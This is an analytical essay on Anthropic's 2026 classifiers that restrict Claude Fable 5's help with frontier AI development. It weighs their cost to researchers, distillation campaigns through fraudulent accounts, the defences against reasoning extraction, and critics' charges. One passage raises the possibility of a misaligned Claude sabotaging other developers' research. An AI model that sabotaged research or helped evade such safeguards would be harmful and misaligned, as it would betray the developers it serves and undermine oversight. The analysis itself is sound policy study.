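Some tests are practically impossible to run on Fable 5. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program without its source code and asks the model to rebuild it. Anthropic reported scores of 84 to 93 percent for Mythos 5 but no separate result for Fable 5, because Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. Outside evaluators with only public access would face the same block, and the published scores are for a configuration that most customers can't use.

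Researchers can still do much ordinary testing. Cursor, which makes coding tools, ran Fable 5 on its own benchmark and measured 72.9 percent, against 64.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Testing is limited mostly in the restricted subjects, including AI engineering, where several organisations had already found they couldn't test the model fully.

The restrictions could make it harder for the public to learn how close AI systems are to doing AI research by themselves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with Fable 5 and other newer models, which will require asking Fable for the kind of work that its classifiers screen. The two questions in their first study were far from frontier pretraining, so the classifiers may well not flag the new runs. But if an agent on Fable produced a poor paper after several fallbacks, its reviewers would have trouble telling whether the model or the safeguards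 were responsible.

Fable 5.2 makes the problem worse because Anthropic trained a limit into it. A low score on research tasks would therefore be a poor guide to what Anthropic's technology can do, and so to how quickly Anthropic's own researchers might be progressing. METR tested a stronger early version, but most evaluators can't.

### Students, small laboratories and researchers abroad

The limits probably affect well-funded groups most often, because few students build training systems for thousands of chips. But when a small group does lose access, it has fewer alternatives. A doctoral student may be the only engineer on the project, and so can't assign another one to the work as a large company could.

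In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent did about six days of engineering in each of the two main runs for roughly $1,000 to $1,250 of the $3,000 API budget, plus the cost of the processors. Few small laboratories could hire a skilled engineer for a week at that price. If agents help most where engineers are scarce, taking agents away will widen the gap between small and large groups. This is a prediction, because nobody seems to have published flag rates by type of institution.

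Restrictions on use are a bigger obstacle for researchers than price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic also supports research directly. According to its *Announcements* page, in October 2026 it highlighted 20 foundations, institutions and research groups that had joined its AI for Science program. But credits and partnerships only make Claude cheaper, and a classifier will still flag a partner's training code unless Anthropic exempts the partner.

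The evidence of unequal treatment is much firmer for researchers outside the United States. The June order named foreign nationals, and Anthropic's regional policy shuts out people who work for organisations in unsupported countries, whatever they study. A student in Moscow can't use Claude at all, while an American student whose data loader is flagged loses access to one model for one request. Foreign researchers in supported countries are better off, but the June order showed that they can lose access overnight because of their citizenship.

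The least visible loss is work that people never try. A count of blocked requests won't include the genomics researcher who wouldn't even try Fable, as they told Lambert's readers. Some researchers may avoid a subject because they expect trouble, even after Anthropic has corrected the classifier that caused it. Lambert also argues that people won't develop safe habits for using an AI system without clear information about how it works.

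### Moving to other models

Lambert himself found the visible limits manageable. He wrote in June that he could now easily test whether a restriction affected his work with Fable, although he still wanted the best model without one. A researcher can test each task in a project this way, use Fable where it isn't restricted, and use another model for the rest. Researchers can also use Opus 5 from the start, since one weaker model throughout is often better for an experiment than an unpredictable mixture.

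Switching to a rival's hosted model is fairly easy if the software allows it. Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents on OpenClaw so that their setup would work with models from different companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. A researcher who switches still has to rewrite prompts, look for new kinds of mistakes and perhaps repeat earlier experiments for comparison. The rival could also impose its own limits later.

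An open-weight model removes that risk. Using one means giving up some general ability, though perhaps not ability in the restricted field, where GLM-5.3 already scores higher than Fable 5.2 on one benchmark of AI development. Researchers must own or rent suitable hardware, but they can keep the same weights for as long as the project lasts. Lambert said the restrictions had strengthened his wish to keep open AI research viable and pointed to the success of Olmo, a family of open models. He also distinguished building such infrastructure from having to fight for access to the tools of one's trade.

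Many people seem to have moved to other developers' models in 2026. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a model router, fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek took a clear lead. The newspaper links the growing interest in open models to the US government's moves against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Given their timing, the restrictions are unlikely to explain most of the fall. Anthropic's limits on AI development began on June 9, and the export order came three days later. If the 33 percent is an average for all of June, and the three companies had kept their 55 percent share until June 8, their share would have had to drop to 25 percent on June 9 and stay there for the rest of the month. It is far more plausible that the decline started earlier in the year.

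Price is one likely cause, since Dawn reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Quality is another likely cause, since around the time of the restrictions the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. Customers had also begun to spread their risk. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that nobody buys from only one AI company any more.

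The OpenRouter figures have other limits as a measure of what researchers did. They cover everyone who uses the service, and these users can switch models more easily than a company with a direct contract can. The figures also combine the three companies' shares, so we can't tell whether Anthropic lost more than Google, which had imposed no comparable limit. A company's share can also fall while its use rises. If total traffic on OpenRouter doubled between January and June, the three companies together handled a fifth more traffic in June than in January. Monthly figures for each company that counted machine learning work separately would be much better evidence of whether researchers left Claude because of the restrictions.

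## Whether the restrictions slow the developers they target

The losses to researchers would be easier to accept if Anthropic's limits held back developers who might otherwise build dangerous systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a complete argument that they do. In the system card for Fable 5, the company traces its limits on AI development to section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks from its models that came out in February. The section is about a page long. A full case for the limits needs four premises:

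1. Anthropic's models speed up AI development.
2. Other developers may use that speed to build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.
3. Withholding Claude's help slows those developers down.
4. The gain from slowing them exceeds the cost of the limits.

Section 6.1 supports only the first two. Anthropic writes there that it may be "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without comparable safeguards. Other companies can distil its models, or learn from leaks and from studying what Claude can do. Claude's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. The section doesn't mention a competitor's engineers using Claude to write training code, which is the kind of work the classifiers block. Anthropic also doesn't argue there that withholding help would slow anyone, or that the result would justify the drawbacks.

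### How much Claude speeds up AI development

In June Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for automating AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic found that neither condition was met. Claude helped substantially with well-defined tasks, mostly in engineering and much less in research judgment, but this fell well short of a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Anthropic relied partly on internal measures that it keeps mostly private for competitive reasons.

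Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on a combined measure of many benchmarks, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Both were above the long-run trend by a similar amount. If each model were speeding up work on the next, the gap above the trend should have grown. The similar gaps are reasonable evidence against runaway acceleration, but the two scores' margins of error overlap, so this test could easily miss a moderate speedup.

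Anthropic's estimate had changed little by August. It said in a new risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September it claimed that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The two claims are compatible. If Claude had done its 26 percent of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, the whole would have taken 74 percent as long, so Anthropic would have moved 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes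 over 90% of its code*.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The company has reasons to estimate low, which keeps a model under a safety threshold, and to estimate high, which impresses customers and investors.

In June, METR did a partial outside check, running Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would need more time and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

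METR had been more critical of the February report, in which Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in two versions, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. The reviewers did not think that Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion", so outsiders can't rule out a larger speedup than Anthropic reports.

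Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out a tension between Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is well below its threshold for accelerating AI research and its view that the same ability is dangerous enough to keep from competitors. The two positions are compatible, because a 35 percent speedup would be useful to a competitor even though it falls short of a doubling. But if Claude provides only a moderate speedup, taking it away can only slow a team moderately.

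Restrictions that achieve little now might become useful if AI systems begin to improve themselves, provided that competitors still lack tools of similar strength. The Decoder describes this as one of three futures that Anthropic set out in June. In another, progress levels off, which Anthropic considers unlikely. In the third, AI makes small companies enormously productive while people still choose the direction, and Anthropic believes it is on this path. If AI systems improved themselves without people, small differences between developers' tools would matter much more, because each gain would speed up the next.

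### Whether other developers would be less careful

Anthropic's best example of a less careful developer is China's Zhipu AI. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted hacking skills from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks, and found it could build complete exploits. As with any open-weight model, skilled users can remove its safeguards. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation.

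The premise that the restricted developers have weak safeguards is much less plausible for OpenAI and Google, which also restrict dangerous uses of their models. Anthropic's limits still apply to them. If the limits were based on weak safeguards, Anthropic could exempt developers whose safeguards matched its own, but it doesn't.

Anthropic also admits in the *Risk Report* that it "isn't obvious" whether accelerating AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and it may bring advanced AI before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress is even harder to control. By this reasoning, slowing a careful American competitor could increase risk.

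Anthropic's statement in June that it was targeting foreign adversaries fits the premise better. Its regional rules already exclude Chinese companies, so the classifiers affect them only when they gain access through a false account or a reseller.

### What competitors can use instead

A competitor that loses Claude's help loses only the difference between Claude and the next best tool. If a project takes t months with Claude, it takes

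T = t × a/b

months with the substitute, where a is how many times faster Claude makes the team and b is the same figure for the substitute. Suppose Claude makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the substitute makes it 1.4 times as fast. A twelve-month project then takes 12.9 months, a delay of about 26 days. With no AI at all it would take 18 months. These speeds are invented, but they show why the effect of the limits depends so heavily on the substitutes.

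The largest competitors have models of their own. OpenAI's and Google's terms also restrict using their models to build competing ones, but neither company appears to have announced a classifier like Anthropic's for AI development in general. A developer without a strong model can therefore probably get engineering help from GPT or Gemini, though this would breach the contract if its product competes with theirs.

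The leading models were close in quality before Fable 5 came out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's had 1,481 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. Under the rating formula, a lead of d points implies that people prefer the higher-rated model in this share of comparisons:

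1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's model should therefore win about 53 percent of the time against OpenAI's and 61 percent against DeepSeek's. These ratings measure which answers people like, and two models that chat equally well may differ greatly in how well they handle distributed training. Fable 5 also widened the gap. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, claimed at the launch that the model scored 10 to 20 points above Opus 4.8 and other frontier models.

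Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to restrict. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that they were roughly four months behind the best closed models. With that lag, an open model as strong as Fable 5 would have appeared around early October. Anthropic would have released something better by then, so a competitor that used only open models would always have tools about four months behind the best. This would slow its work somewhat, but not enough to put it another four months behind every year.

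The average lag may also be a poor guide to the lag in the restricted work, since GLM-5.3 already beats the deliberately weakened Fable 5.2 on one benchmark of AI development.

Older Claude models are another substitute. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the training of a small language model run faster. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of 69.6 times, compared with 32.6 times for Opus 4.8, which answered flagged requests in June. This gap probably overstates what a flagged user lost, because Opus 4.8 usually judged its result good enough after one more round of improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to the best from the older Opus 4.7, which averaged 50.7 times. An engineer who told Opus 4.8 to keep going might have recovered much of the difference.

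None of these speedups applies to a frontier training run. The test uses a small model, and a large developer's engineers have already removed most of the obvious waste from their code. Large developers also need chips, electricity and data, and help from Claude can't replace those.

There is one good sign that the substitutes are imperfect: some competitors have gone to great trouble to get Claude's answers.

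### Distillation campaigns and defences

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its models. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the requests, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it identified MiniMax from technical data attached to the requests and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it was not content with a slightly older one.

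Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities distilled from American models, and that people who overlook this wrongly conclude that US export controls on chips have failed. If this is right, distillation is part of the reason the lag is only four months, and better defences could lengthen it. Claude's refusals on AI development would then matter more, because the open substitutes would be weaker. However, Anthropic's evidence shows only that companies collected Claude's outputs, not how much worse their models would have been without them.

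On October 12, 2026, Anthropic reported much stronger defences. They mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Another model learns more from training on this text than from training on the final answer alone.

Anthropic has made it harder to move reasoning data between accounts and conversations. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. The company also bans persistent offenders, limits their use and charges them for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

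Anthropic says these measures reduced the data harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company also expressed this reduction as distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

Clubic reports that the estimate rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations. News reports don't explain how the company counted the tokens. Anthropic can count the tokens distillers extract only if it recognises the distillers. If some have learned to look like ordinary customers, the count misses their tokens and the fall looks larger than it is. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

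The figure also covers only reasoning. A competitor can still collect Claude's final answers, though these are less useful for training. The defences came too late to affect GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can already download.

Even if the estimate is accurate, it is weak evidence about the limits on engineering help, because distillation is much easier to spot. A distiller needs millions of answers, usually from many accounts doing similar things. Twenty engineers each sending 50 requests every working day would send about 250,000 a year, a fiftieth of MiniMax's total, and most would look like ordinary programming. A few dozen good answers about a failing cluster could also help a developer more than thousands of routine ones.

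Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much either set of restrictions has slowed a competitor. Such an estimate would be difficult to make, because outsiders don't know how quickly a company like Zhipu would have progressed with full access to Claude. If open-weight models fell further behind closed ones after October, that would be some evidence of a slowdown, though chip shortages or a strong new closed model could also widen the gap.

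### Whether the gain is worth the cost

The restrictions may do little harm to researchers overall, even if they do a lot of harm to a few laboratories. If they weaken the answers to only a few requests in every ten thousand, as Anthropic estimated for its original safeguard, a short delay to a dangerous project could justify them. A month's delay might give governments time to write a rule, or security teams time to repair software before a new model can attack it.

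The delay is useful only if it affects developers who would have used the time badly and if society uses the extra month well. Anthropic has not published an estimate for either condition. It also acknowledges that acceleration might reduce risk. This makes the benefit harder to calculate, because slowing some developers could increase risk.

Anthropic also counts the limits as a moderate protection against a misaligned Claude sabotaging another large developer's research, because they discourage such developers from using Fable 5 for that work. This protects developers only from faults in Claude. If they use another company's model instead, that model could be misaligned.

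Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic to prevent distillation. At Fable 5's launch prices, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million as input or $50 million as output, so Anthropic may have lost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Some legitimate developers had to change their software to comply with the new rules on reasoning data.

### The charge that Anthropic exempts itself

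Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out in June that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. As a result, he wrote, "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases".

Anthropic's own documents support part of this objection. Anthropic warns in its *Risk Report* that rapid automated research could upset the balance of power within and between nations, even if people remain in control of the AI. It also says that faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, which is true whoever causes it. If the leading developer continues at full speed, holding back those behind it doesn't give the world more time before the most capable systems arrive.

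The best reply is in the same report, where Anthropic explains why it builds frontier models. It argues that a company at the frontier can develop safety practices under commercial pressure and show others that they are affordable. Such a company can also study dangerous abilities early and speak to governments with more authority. Anthropic adds that its position at the frontier isn't "something to be preserved at all costs".

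This is a reason for Anthropic to stay near the front, but it doesn't show that a wider lead is safer. A developer with a long lead could slow down when it found a problem, so the lead might give it time for safety work. But *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Slowing those developers would address that concern, but outsiders have no firm promise that Anthropic would use the time to be more careful.

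### The charge of commercial motive

Dean Ball complained that the hidden limits had greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, had made that argument in 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI.

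Anthropic benefits commercially if its competitors get less help. Goldman reports that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. Investors will pay more for a company whose lead looks secure. Customers, by contrast, benefit from stronger competition among developers, which tends to lower prices.

The scope of the classifiers is better evidence of motive than the lost sales, which don't settle the question here or for the regional rules. Anthropic's contract covers any competing product, but the AI development classifiers target only work on frontier language models. If Anthropic cared only about sales, it would have good reason to hinder rival coding tools too. But it would probably have offered access to developers with strong safeguards if safety were its only concern.

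Mowshowitz thinks the motive matters less than the critics suppose. He considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others using its best product to build competing models, even if the reason is partly or mainly competitive. He also argues that the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable 5 was no public Fable 5, which would have left everyone using Opus. But he criticised Anthropic for hiding the limits and for presenting them so insistently as a safety measure.

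His defence is a good account of what a company may do with its own product. Few people expect a carmaker to lend its engineers to a rival. But a company's right to refuse doesn't mean that refusing benefits the public. If Anthropic's aim is mainly competitive, it can't also ask scientists to accept the inconvenience for the sake of safety, and governments would have less reason to encourage other developers to adopt similar restrictions.

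### The charge that concentration slows science

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the restrictions on behalf of other fields. He imagined Claude refusing to help people who develop AI to treat cancer or Alzheimer's disease. He wrote that concentrating such abilities in a few companies "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress".

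Anthropic would reply that its limits cover only frontier language models and do not affect most AI research. If the classifiers worked perfectly, they would not affect a team training a small model to find tumours in scans. In practice they make mistakes, and in June the separate biology classifier hindered medical research much more than the one for AI development did. Neyshabur worries more about the direction of policy. He said he had been predicting such restrictions for eight months, and a company that accepts this reasoning for language models could extend it to other kinds of AI.

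If GPT, Gemini and open models are nearly as good as Claude at the restricted work, the limits barely slow competitors or science. If those substitutes are much worse, the limits could hold back both dangerous and valuable projects. This makes it hard for critics to argue that the limits are both futile and disastrous for science, or for Anthropic to claim that they slow competitors a lot while barely affecting researchers.

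Anthropic's limits could delay a doctoral student more than the company they are meant to slow. A serious competitor can work around a refusal because it has engineers, money and often a model of its own, while a student may have none of these.

### Slowing the whole industry instead

Anthropic has also argued for slowing AI development by agreement. In June 2026 it called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It said that slowing development would likely be good if it were possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* welcomed the warning but said the company had understated the "extraordinary barriers" to control.

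In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and said OpenAI would match that commitment.

Coordinated pacing would answer Howard's objection, because Anthropic would have to slow down too. It would also largely remove the problem of substitutes among the companies that joined, whereas the limits on Claude can delay only developers that depend on it. If an agreement slowed every leading developer by 10 percent, a system due in 12 months would take 13.3 months (12 ÷ 0.9), a delay of about 40 days, whichever of them built it.

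An agreement on pace is much harder to achieve than a restriction that one developer places on its own models. Anthropic could switch on its classifiers the day it released Fable 5, without anyone else's consent. An agreement needs a measure of progress that all sides accept and inspectors who can see unreleased models, and it has to satisfy the competition rules on agreements among rivals.

As a smaller first step, the companies could adopt the same limits on engineering help. A competitor that Claude refused to help could then no longer turn to GPT or Gemini, and would have to rely on open models or its own. Anthropic already says that stopping distillation requires cooperation between model developers and cloud companies. But the largest developers would still be free to use their own best models, so Howard's objection would apply to all of them. A student flagged by mistake could turn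 only to an open model.

The limits on Claude make more sense alongside a general slowdown than as a replacement for one. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, developers outside the agreement would have a chance to catch up, and distilling the leaders' models or using them for engineering would be among the cheapest ways to do it. Restrictions that made this harder would help keep the agreement stable, because its members would have less reason to fear being overtaken.
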